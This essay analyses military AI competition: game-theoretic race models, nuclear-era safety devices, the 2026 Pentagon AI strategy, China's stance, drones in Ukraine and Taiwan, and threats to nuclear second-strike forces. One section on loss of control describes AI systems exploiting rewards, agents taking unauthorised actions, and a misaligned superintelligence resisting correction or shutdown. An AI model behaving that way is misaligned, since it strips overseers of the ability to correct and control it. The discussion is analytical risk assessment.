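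In the 2013 model, risk falls when there is less enmity between teams or when the technology rewards skill over corner-cutting, and it usually rises with extra teams. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. This result is a poor argument for secrecy, because better intelligence removed a reason to build during the missile gap, and later models partly disagree with it. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds that rivals who learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but drop their precautions if they turn out to be close. In that model, public information is usually less risky than private information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

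The model assumes a single winner, which fits a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) better than a race to build drones. The second-best drone fleet is still useful, which weakens the motive to cut corners. But both sides in a military race usually deploy their systems. If A and B each deployed at a safety level of 0.5 and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 75 percent.

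### When safety work raises the total risk

Stafford and colleagues show that making a weapon safer does not always make a race safer. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A disaster hurts both states and is worse for each than losing the race. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk, so both have some reason to wait.

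In one example, enmity between the states is fairly low and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20 percent, two states that are tied in the race can both settle for the weaker one. If it is below about 17 percent, they deploy the powerful version at every stage of the race. So if engineers cut the powerful version's risk from 21 percent to 16, both states switch to it, and the risk of each deployment rises from 5 percent to 16.

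A small safety improvement can raise the total risk when fear of an accident is what holds states back and the improvement removes that fear but not most of the danger. A much larger improvement would lower the total risk. A small one would also lower it if the states were already deploying their most powerful versions at every stage, which bitter enemies are more likely to do. Stafford and colleagues worried in 2022 that partial progress might persuade governments to field fully autonomous weapons, which the major powers had until then avoided for fear of mistakes. That restraint has since weakened, as Russia's self-targeting Lancet drones show, so the case for making such weapons safer is stronger.

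The same model suggests that a close race is sometimes safer than an unequal one. A state so far behind that it has little chance of winning tends to wait. A bitter rival that is only somewhat behind may gamble on an immature system, and the leader may then hurry to finish first. If that rival catches up, it can field an equally effective system at less risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired 338 participants, who chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that also paid more. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Participants were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Their attitudes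 to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their behaviour.

Players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Position in the race had a statistically significant effect in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113), and the researchers turned to this question only after their original predictions had failed. The players were also volunteers competing for small sums, and defence ministries may behave differently. Still, the finding that people respond to an opponent's risks by taking their own is more robust, and it matters most for two governments watching each other.

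### A faulty warhead and a coded lock

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the US Navy moved up its schedule for the Polaris submarine missile by more than two years. The first submarine to carry it went on patrol in November 1960. Early tests of the missile's W47 warhead had shown that accidentally setting off the explosive at one point could cause a small nuclear blast. A moratorium on nuclear tests that began in late 1958 kept the designers from proving a new design, so they put a neutron-absorbing wire into the core instead. A small motor was supposed to pull the wire out when the warhead was armed.

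The wire grew brittle in storage and could snap or jam, which would keep the warhead from exploding. Later estimates were that between half and three-quarters of the warheads were likely duds, and the weapons laboratory had to rebuild them. For several years, the United States had far fewer working warheads at sea than it thought, in the force meant to be its surest means of retaliation. Haste was only part of the cause. The moratorium, an attempt to restrain the arms race, also stopped tests that might have produced a better design.

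Permissive action links are the best example of a safety device that a superpower adopted despite the arms race. They are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. President Eisenhower had given commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. Stafford and colleagues note that he did so even though he knew it raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, some of which allied forces would have fired.

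Military officers feared that a lock might stop a weapon from working in wartime, and the Navy kept locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Kennedy's order succeeded partly because the locks gave the president more control over his own forces, which he had reason to want whatever the Soviet Union did. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States shared information about the locks with the Soviet Union, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered the United States too. An AI equivalent would be a dependable way to recall a drone swarm. It would be harder to test than a coded lock, which a technician can check on a bench, because a learned system's behaviour depends on circumstances that its testers may not have thought of.

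### What the Pentagon has ordered

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth uses the term "AI arms race", which Scharre had rejected, and asks the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants them to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Seven priority projects, including one on software agents that help plan and carry out attacks, had six months to give a first demonstration.

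Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting and hiring rules, and wants officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth said in a speech that the Pentagon now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which followed Hegseth's own strategy, also tells leaders to dismantle barriers.

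The argument for this approach is that the Pentagon has been too slow. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano write that the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, thinks it has historically used too little AI. Hegseth wants to replace long formal tests with constant experiments in the field, with feedback in days. Soldiers find faults that laboratories miss, but they find the frequent ones first. If a drone flies 300 times without mistaking a ferry for a landing craft, its owner can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flights without a mistake. The public text of the strategy requires measurements of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not of how often systems fail.

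Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, pulls in the other direction. The version of January 2023 set these requirements, among others:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Testers must verify the hardware and software, and try out the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
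- The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its operators intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.
- After a change to the software, testers must check that its safety features still work, and a system that changes through learning may have to go through testing again.
- Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

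Fielding each new model within 30 days of its public release leaves little time for thorough retesting. The directive covers weapons but not software such as Maven that recommends targets to a person, so it doesn't apply to much of this rushed fielding. Hegseth's strategy doesn't mention the directive, but it requires the Pentagon's AI office to align existing AI policy with the new priorities. Because the directive is not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive some of its testing rules. The board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires of major weapons before full production. In May 2025, Hegseth had already cut about half the staff of the office that oversees those tests.

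In terms of the 2013 model, he is betting that µ is small and that speed decides the contest. If data, training and skilled crews matter more than speed, the Pentagon will gain little by testing less.

### What China has said and done

China's official position is more cautious. In a paper on military AI submitted to a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021, it urged governments to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to seek absolute military superiority. In 2018 its diplomats had supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Their definition was very narrow, covering only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. A drone with a working recall signal would not count. China joined an international call for responsible military AI in The Hague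 in 2023, but declined to endorse a more detailed document in Seoul the next year, which the United States supported.

The Chinese military is in a hurry as well. In 2020 the Communist Party leadership called for faster development of "intelligentised" forces and set a modernisation goal for 2027, the army's centenary. The work the Indian Express described on drone swarms that need no human input fits that goal better than China's diplomatic language. But a Chinese regulation that took effect in February 2022 requires performance tests, trials under combat conditions and further assessment once equipment is in service. Outsiders know little about how strictly the army applies it to AI.

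Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese officers and engineers. Sam Bresnick, an analyst at Georgetown University, reviewed 59 of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found many worries about unreliable systems, poor data and inadequate testing. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data of its own. Hegseth's strategy lists two decades of such data as an American advantage. The shortage could make Chinese commanders more careful, or their systems could fail in ways that no exercise has revealed.

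Neither the United States nor China can inspect the other's test results. A Chinese planner who reads that U.S. officials see testing as an obstacle has reason to expect the United States to field systems hastily, and an American who watches drone swarms at a Chinese air show may dismiss China's talk of restraint. Officials in each country can then tell their own testers that the other side isn't waiting for testing to finish.

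### Loss of control as a third risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence risks loss of control over the technology, as well as defeat and war. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making a system pursue its makers' actual aims. In 2026 AI agents at more than one organisation took actions that their developers had not authorised. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more power and is not switched off, so a misaligned superintelligence might resist correction, and people might be unable to overcome its resistance.

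A race makes this worse, in their view, because developing powerful AI is faster without attention to safety. Competition leaves less time for alignment research, draws money away from it and encourages secrecy between the governments that most need to share results. Officials may come to prefer a considerable risk of losing control to certain defeat. If several states can build such a system, the least cautious one can determine the outcome for all.

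The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against the idea that AI will improve itself at runaway speed, and the political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, and that a threat can be real before people understand it. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the risk as zero, but it doesn't help readers judge whether the risk is 1 percent or 30 percent. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Such surveys show that many experts are worried, but experts have often been wrong about dates.

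Others accept the danger and conclude that the United States should race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe a related argument that alignment researchers may need the most advanced systems, both to study and to help with the work, in which case slower development would also slow safety research. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the leading country slowing down when it should. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so, and ask why China would wait quietly for the United States to finish.

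It is also uncertain whether China is in this race at all. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to try. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which points to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence. This is a company's plan rather than the government's, though the two are harder to separate in China.

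The think tank's wider objection is that an American pause would give China the advantage. Roussel and colleagues test this with a model in which two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on expert surveys. A catastrophe counts as a loss of C, and a safe victory as a gain of 1.

In a simplified case, the states are equally strong, defeat is worth 0, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses can expect 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 when C is above about 2.3. Above that level, a state does better to keep a mutual pause than to break it. But if the rival is already racing, pausing gives up any chance of victory and leaves the risk at 15 percent, so racing is the better choice however large C is. In the fuller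 model, a state that pauses may still win, so a large enough C can make pausing the best choice whatever the rival does. When the states are close to equal in strength and C is lower, both race.

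## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders in conventional war

The offence-defence balance helps determine whether an arms build-up dies down or keeps growing. Suppose that state A spends an extra $100 million on forces that could attack state B. If B can offset them with $50 million of its own, and A then needs only $25 million to feel as safe as before, and so on, total spending comes to $200 million. If each side instead needs $1.50 to offset every dollar, the next rounds cost $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and spending keeps rising. This is Richardson's condition again, and the offence-defence balance affects how strongly each country has to react. The more the balance favours attackers, the worse the security dilemma. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera points out that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that attacking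 is easier than usual.

### Jervis's four cases

In the example above, A reacts to B's spending because it cannot be sure that B's new weapons are only for defence. In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis described four cases, based on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
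|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look the same** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy what aggressors buy, and both have reason to strike first. | The security dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe. |
| **Weapons look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and they get warning of an attack, but aggression may still pay. | Doubly stable. Each side can protect itself without alarming the other. |

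Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, largely because governments wrongly believed that attackers win quickly. Prussia's short, victorious wars had persuaded them of this, and they did not learn that trenches and machine guns favoured defenders until after they had attacked. He thought that most periods of history resembled the case in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look the same.

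Targeting software belongs in the top row of the table, since the same program can serve attack or defence. Its column depends on whether attackers or defenders are easier to find. Attackers have to move, which makes them easier to spot, but a defender's radars and headquarters are often in known places.

Drone swarms are harder to classify as offensive or defensive because it depends heavily on their range. A drone that flies 15 km cannot threaten a country across a wide strait, so on an island it is almost purely defensive. On a land border, the same drone can advance with an army. Long-range swarms would be especially dangerous if they became cheap enough to overwhelm most defences.

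AI-assisted air defence is the best candidate for the doubly stable case, since interceptors around a city cannot seize land. But Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on air defences that protected its advancing troops, so mobile launchers are less reassuring than fixed ones.

A rival can estimate a drone's range from its size and fuel, but even visible differences between weapons may not reassure the rival. Blagden (2021) notes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that offensive realists, who expect states to seek power whenever they can, see little hope of learning a state's intentions from the weapons it buys.

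*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that a larger offensive advantage is not always worse. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much stronger than offence. When offence is much stronger, war is likely but tends to be short and less damaging. They do worst when neither is much stronger, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. If this is right, drones that reduce a defender's advantage without removing it could do more harm than drones that make conquest easy.

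### How the balance changes as both sides build more

Analysts often treat the offence-defence balance as a fixed property of an era's technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask instead what happens when both sides double their forces and nothing else changes. Their model of a ground invasion works like this:

1. The attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender doesn't know which it will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly.
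2. No more than M units can usefully fight at one point, because troops and vehicles get in each other's way.
3. Each defending unit at a point destroys B attacking units. Any attackers left over break through.

Suppose a front has 10 points, the attacker can fit at most 1 unit at each, and it loses 2 units for every defending unit it faces. If both sides have 1 unit and the defender spreads its unit evenly, the attacker can send everything to one point, where it faces only 0.1 units. It loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. With 2 or 3 units each, 1.2 get through. With 4 each, 0.8 get through, and with 5 each, none do. The defender then has 0.5 units at every point, enough to destroy the most that the attacker can fit there, so extra attackers no longer help.

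Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. As both sides' forces grow, the attacker can at first exploit gaps in the defense, but eventually the defender has enough forces to leave no gaps. Before landing in Normandy in 1944, the Allies deceived the Germans into guarding many possible landing places. Allied troops already crowded one of the five beaches where they landed. With far more troops on both sides, Germany might have held every plausible beach.

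Searching for software flaws follows the same pattern. Suppose a system has 10 unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds 1, the attacker will on average have found 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds 5, the number rises to 2.5, and if each finds all 10, it falls to zero. AI that speeds up the search could therefore help attackers first and defenders later, as long as programmers don't add new flaws faster than defenders find them.

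### Drones against interceptors

Defenders benefit from scale only if they can cover every route to the target. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship can do this by firing missiles at incoming missiles. Every interceptor has some chance of missing, and too many in the air would interfere with each other. If the ship spreads D interceptors evenly among A incoming missiles, and each interceptor hits with probability P, the expected number of missiles that get past is A(1 − P)^(D/A).

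The formula also fits a simple drone raid. Suppose that interceptors hit 70 percent of the time and the defender fires one at each drone. Then 3 of 10 drones get through, or 30 of 100, or 300 of 1,000. A ship that could survive 3 hits would be safe only from the smallest raid. To keep the expected number of hits to 3 or fewer, it would need these interceptors:

| Attacking drones | Interceptors needed if 70% hit | Interceptors needed if 90% hit |
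|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 300 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |

If a drone and an interceptor each cost a hypothetical $20,000, the largest raid costs $20 million. Defending against it costs $100 million at the lower hit rate, and better guidance reduces that difference but does not eliminate it.

Having time to see which drones have survived before firing again helps the defender more. With a 70 percent hit rate and up to five shots at each drone, the defender would use about 1,425 interceptors on average against 1,000 drones, instead of 5,000. AI could help by tracking the survivors and reassigning interceptors within seconds. But AI could also help the attacker make all its drones arrive at once, leaving no time for a second shot.

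Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones have a better chance than missiles of blocking every route of attack, since drones can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. They call this plausible but far from certain. If they are right, swarms would favour attackers while both sides' fleets were small and defenders once the fleets were very large. A government that judged the technology by its first few battles could therefore wrongly expect it to keep favouring attackers.

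### A quick victory over Taiwan

Deterrence by denial depends on what an attacker expects before it attacks. Mearsheimer judges this by the strategy open to the attacker rather than mainly by counting forces. A blitzkrieg tempts attackers because it promises a quick victory, while the prospect of a war of attrition puts them off. acTVism's *Episode 1 Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026) describes a third strategy, limited aims, in which a state seizes a small piece of territory and then switches to defence. In the interview *Conventional Deterrence*, Mearsheimer (2018) calls this strategy unattractive because limited wars tend to escalate, but says that states sometimes choose it when the political pressure for war is strong enough, as Egypt did in 1973.

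To conquer Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, China would have to carry an army across a strait about 130 km wide at its narrowest. The defence analyst Michael Gerson treats preventing a quick victory as a central part of modern conventional deterrence. In Taiwan's case, that means preventing China from winning before American forces could arrive in strength. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said he wanted to use unmanned weapons to turn the strait into a "hellscape" for a month, to gain time for other forces.

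Massed drones could make this threat believable. Landing ships are large and slow, and China could not quickly replace them, so a defence that often missed might still sink enough of them. Drones with a range of 100 km or more would also weaken the attacker's advantage in the invasion model, where the defender has to spread its forces because it doesn't know where the attack will come. A drone based near one beach could fly to another. A Chinese government that expected to lose its landing fleet this way would face attrition at best.

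China could use similar drones to attack first, sending them in waves against Taiwan's radars, launchers and stores of interceptors. The table above shows why large waves would be hard to stop. If these raids destroyed most of Taiwan's drones on the ground, a quick victory would look possible again. Taiwan's ability to hide and disperse its drones may therefore matter more than how many it has. Taiwan would also struggle to bring in replacements by sea, while Chinese factories could keep producing.

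Drones might also make a limited attack more tempting, because if they make ground hard to retake, they help anyone who can seize it by surprise. Quemoy, the island that worried Schelling and is now usually called Kinmen, is only a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, within reach of small, cheap drones. If China seized it, China would become the defender and could use those drones to hold it.

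### Drones and the front line in Ukraine

Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that its drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026. In September, drones accounted for 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties, or about 70 percent, according to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). These are Ukrainian figures, and they may be too high. The ministry says that it verifies each hit on video, but units have reason to claim as many hits as they can because they earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment. The drones' share could also be inflated because drones film their targets and shells do not. Still, NATO sources in Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) agree that drones cause most battlefield wounds.

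Russia's advance has almost stopped. It gained an average of 300 square kilometres a month in 2024 and 400 in 2025, but only 11 in 2026, according to an AFP analysis in Boursorama's *Guerre en Ukraine* (2026) that uses maps from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank. Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* reports a gain of just under 20 square kilometres in November 2026. UA.News' *New Record* (2026) gives Ukraine's count of Russian casualties that month as 68,104, or about 3,400 for each square kilometre gained. This ratio is of limited use because it depends on net gains, and it is meaningless for months like October, when Russia lost ground overall.

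Drones were already causing most of the casualties in 2025, when the Russian army was advancing much faster, so their use does not by itself explain why the advance stopped. George Barros, an ISW analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026), credits a newer Ukrainian campaign of drone strikes on supply routes well behind the front. In 2025 Russian lorries could drive to within about 20 miles of the fighting with little fear of attack. Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine also ordered 300 percent more drones in 2026 than in 2025. A defender closing its gaps, as Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, would produce this pattern, but Ukraine's fortifications or the poor training of Russian recruits might also explain it.

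Ukraine has used drones to attack as well. In Operation Vivaldi, which began in September 2026, its drones first cut Russian supplies and then hit Russian drone pilots as infantry and armoured vehicles moved forward. The Ukrainian commander claimed gains of 277 square kilometres by mid-October, while AFP counted roughly 230 for September and October. Tanks had become rare at the front because drones could destroy them up to 20 km away, but Barros thinks the operation showed how an army can use them again if it prepares first. He adds that the unit involved was one of Ukraine's best and had ample resources, so others may not be able to repeat its success.

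The 70 percent figure is good evidence that cheap drones are deadly, but the casualty figures are little help in judging the effect of AI, since they do not separate drones that a pilot steered all the way from drones that guided themselves. Ukraine has self-steering drones, but both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which keep a pilot in control despite jamming. In Operation Vivaldi, killing Russian pilots would have achieved little if their drones had not needed them.

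### From a land war to the Taiwan Strait

Kempkey and colleagues treat wars like the one in Ukraine as a possible cause of war between great powers. In one of their models, the yearly risk of a great-power war is the rate of great-power crises, times the chance that a crisis becomes a war, times a multiplier for the effect of smaller wars. With one crisis every 5 years and a 1 in 50 chance that each leads to war, the risk would be 0.4 percent a year, and a multiplier of 1.25 would raise it to 0.5 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, because Kempkey and colleagues judge the direction of the effect and not its size. They think the danger from faster competition in military AI depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers. In their view, Ukraine "arguably demonstrates defense-dominant technologies", though future AI could reverse this.

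Chinese and American planners are studying the war in Ukraine, but a war over Taiwan would be different. Mearsheimer says that conventional deterrence between China and the United States largely involves air and naval forces. An invasion fleet could not hide the way Russian infantry can when they creep forward in small groups through ruins. Russia can also replace many of the soldiers it loses, and NATO officials think it will accept rising losses for shrinking gains. China, by contrast, would have to stop if it lost its landing ships, however many soldiers it was prepared to lose. On the other hand, the small drones that do much of the killing in Ukraine could not cross the Taiwan Strait, and drones that could would be larger, more expensive and easier to shoot down.

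The naval side of the same war is more relevant. Ukraine has almost no large warships, but its explosive drone boats sank a Russian landing ship in February 2024, and its drones and missiles together drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea. This is evidence that cheap unmanned weapons can keep a stronger navy out of contested waters. But the fleet was fairly small, and it was not trying to land an army under the cover of a large modern air force that had already spent days hunting for the defender's launch sites.

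Ukraine's drones also came too late to show whether drones deter an attack. In February 2022 Russia sent columns towards Kyiv, apparently hoping to win within days, which fits Mearsheimer's theory. Ukraine built its large drone force only after that attack had failed. Taiwan's drones could deter China only if they impressed Chinese leaders before a war. The war in Ukraine can help persuade those leaders that such weapons work, but not that Taiwan has enough of them or that they would survive the first night of an attack.

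## Whether nuclear forces can survive an AI-assisted first strike

Like Taiwan's drones, nuclear weapons meant for retaliation are useful only if they survive a first strike. If enough of them would survive, they can deter an attacker that is stronger in every other respect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, James Fearon gives North Korea as an example. Its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its missiles make it very hard to invade. If AI let an attacker destroy all those missiles at once, the attacker's wealth and conventional strength would matter again.

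Strategists call an attack that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons a "splendid first strike". The attacker has to detect each launcher, distinguish it from lorries and decoys, track it until a warhead arrives, and hit it. The attacker then has to intercept whatever the rival fires back. AI could help with all of these tasks, but how much it helps would vary widely between silos, mobile missiles and submarines.

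### How many launchers survive

Suppose a state has 100 launchers with one warhead each. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher, 10 survive on average. At 99 percent, 1 survives on average. If the outcomes are independent, there is still a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one survives. The attacker needs a success rate of 99.9 percent against each launcher to have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100.

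To destroy a launcher, an attacker must detect, identify, track and strike it. If each step works 97 percent of the time, the attacker destroys only about 89 percent of the launchers. To destroy 99 percent, it needs each step to work about 99.75 percent of the time.

The outcomes may not be independent. Suppose the attacker finds every launcher with a single method that has a 90 percent chance of working everywhere and a 10 percent chance of failing everywhere. The average number of survivors is still 10, but either none survive or all 100 do. The attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying everything, compared with about 1 in 38,000 if the outcomes were independent. So a single breakthrough, such as a way to hear every submarine of one class or to block every launch order, could be far more dangerous than a steady improvement in aim.

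A weakness shared by all the strikes can also ruin the attack. Suppose the attacker is 80 percent confident that its method works. If it does, each launcher has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, and if it doesn't, half the launchers survive. The chance of destroying all 100 is then about 29 percent. Better aim could raise this to at most 80 percent.

Fearon thinks no attacker could be very confident that its method would work, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made a similar point in an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. She asked whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

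### Silos and mobile missiles

Missile silos are easy to find because they don't move, but an attacker has to hit one almost directly, and before its missile has left. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing once satellites and radars report an attack, without waiting for the first explosion. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but one fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 km in about 10 minutes, according to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026). Pimpale doubts that hackers could shut down a warning system, but thinks AI could find software flaws that would let them delay its reports or make officials distrust them.

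Greater accuracy could also make a strike on silos less deadly to civilians. Pimpale cites work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on how precise missiles have become, and he expects future ones could use small warheads with little fallout. He estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to attack. AI might speed up this engineering, but missiles became much more accurate without it.

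AI could help more against the mobile missiles that China and Russia carry on large trucks. During the half-hour an attacking missile takes to arrive, a truck driving at 60 km/h could travel up to 30 km in any direction, which gives an area of about 2,800 square kilometres to search. If analysts first take half an hour to spot the truck in a satellite image, the area grows to 11,300 square kilometres, although roads narrow the search somewhat. Software that recognises the truck at once removes the analysts' delay but not the missile's flight time. To shrink the area further, the attacker has to keep watching the truck and correct the missile's aim in flight, or fire from closer range.

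Continuous satellite surveillance is difficult. According to Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, satellite cameras can see the ground only about 30 percent of the time because of darkness and cloud. Radar works at night and in bad weather, but the Congressional Budget Office found in 2007 that a set of 21 radar satellites, which would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion over 20 years, could image a given place only 20 to 40 percent of the time.

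Commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, but each covers only about a hundredth of the area per orbit that a large radar satellite would have covered. Matching that coverage would take about a hundred of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion, close to the roughly $1 billion that each additional large satellite would have cost. Fetter and Sankaran still think hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide persistent coverage, so the obstacle is cost rather than physics.

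The satellites would produce far more images than people could examine, and AI is well suited to sorting them. But when launchers are rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that 100 launchers are driving among 100,000 similar lorries, and the software correctly identifies 99 percent of each. It finds 99 launchers but also flags about 1,000 lorries, so the attacker needs about 1,100 warheads to hit everything it flags, and still misses one launcher.

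A defender can make its forces harder for the attacker's software to find. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose truck looked exactly like an ordinary goods lorry. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. They add that AI could generate false radio signals so cheaply that a defender could run hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. A defender can also keep its best tricks hidden until a war, so the attacker's software will never have trained on them.

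### Submarines

Radar waves hardly penetrate seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Missile submarines are very quiet, and in 2009 a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other. AI could help navies find them by picking out faint sounds and combining them with other data, such as the slight magnetic disturbance from a steel hull.

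Pimpale also expects satellites to help find submarines. He cites research showing that radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and he proposes adding lasers that could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran are much less optimistic about radar. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect only if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine 100 metres down and moving at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) makes no detectable waves, and missile submarines on patrol have good reason to stay deep and move slowly.

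Two recent studies also conclude that missile submarines are fairly safe. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, considers it highly unlikely that anything will threaten them in the coming decades. Sanchez examined several technologies, including quantum sensors and satellites, and found that only AI applied to sonar improved detection, and only gradually. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that underwater sensors and drones can also protect missile submarines from anything that tries to follow them. This should especially help Russia and China, whose submarines usually stay close to home.

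Underwater drones might still be able to follow a submarine from the moment it leaves port. Pimpale considers them the only way to track submarines consistently and expects AI to help them work more independently. Most current drones have limited endurance and can't communicate over long distances without revealing themselves. A defender could also confuse them by using other drones to play recordings of a submarine.

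The size of the fleet matters too, since one submarine can carry dozens of warheads. If an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each submarine, the chance that at least one survives is 65 percent with 10 at sea and 19 percent with 2.

### Intercepting what is left

Missile defence matters more after a first strike than before one. The table continues the example of 100 launchers with one warhead each, assuming that the attacker's defences stop 80 percent of the warheads fired back and that all outcomes are independent.

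| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers left, on average | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first strike | 100 | 20 | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 2 | 87% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 2% |

A missile defence that intercepts 80 percent of warheads would let 20 through in an attack of 100, which would be a disaster. But after a first strike that destroys 99 percent of the enemy's launchers, the same defence has an 82 percent chance of stopping every warhead fired in retaliation. A state can therefore have reason to fear a rival's defences even if they could never stop its full arsenal.

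The 80 percent figure is generous. Sam Winter-Levy, who was interviewed alongside Lalwani, notes that decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. AI could help distinguish decoys from real warheads, but it would need reliable data on the decoys, and rivals conceal that data and could falsify it during their missile tests. Here too, it is doubtful that interceptors would fail independently, because a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest.

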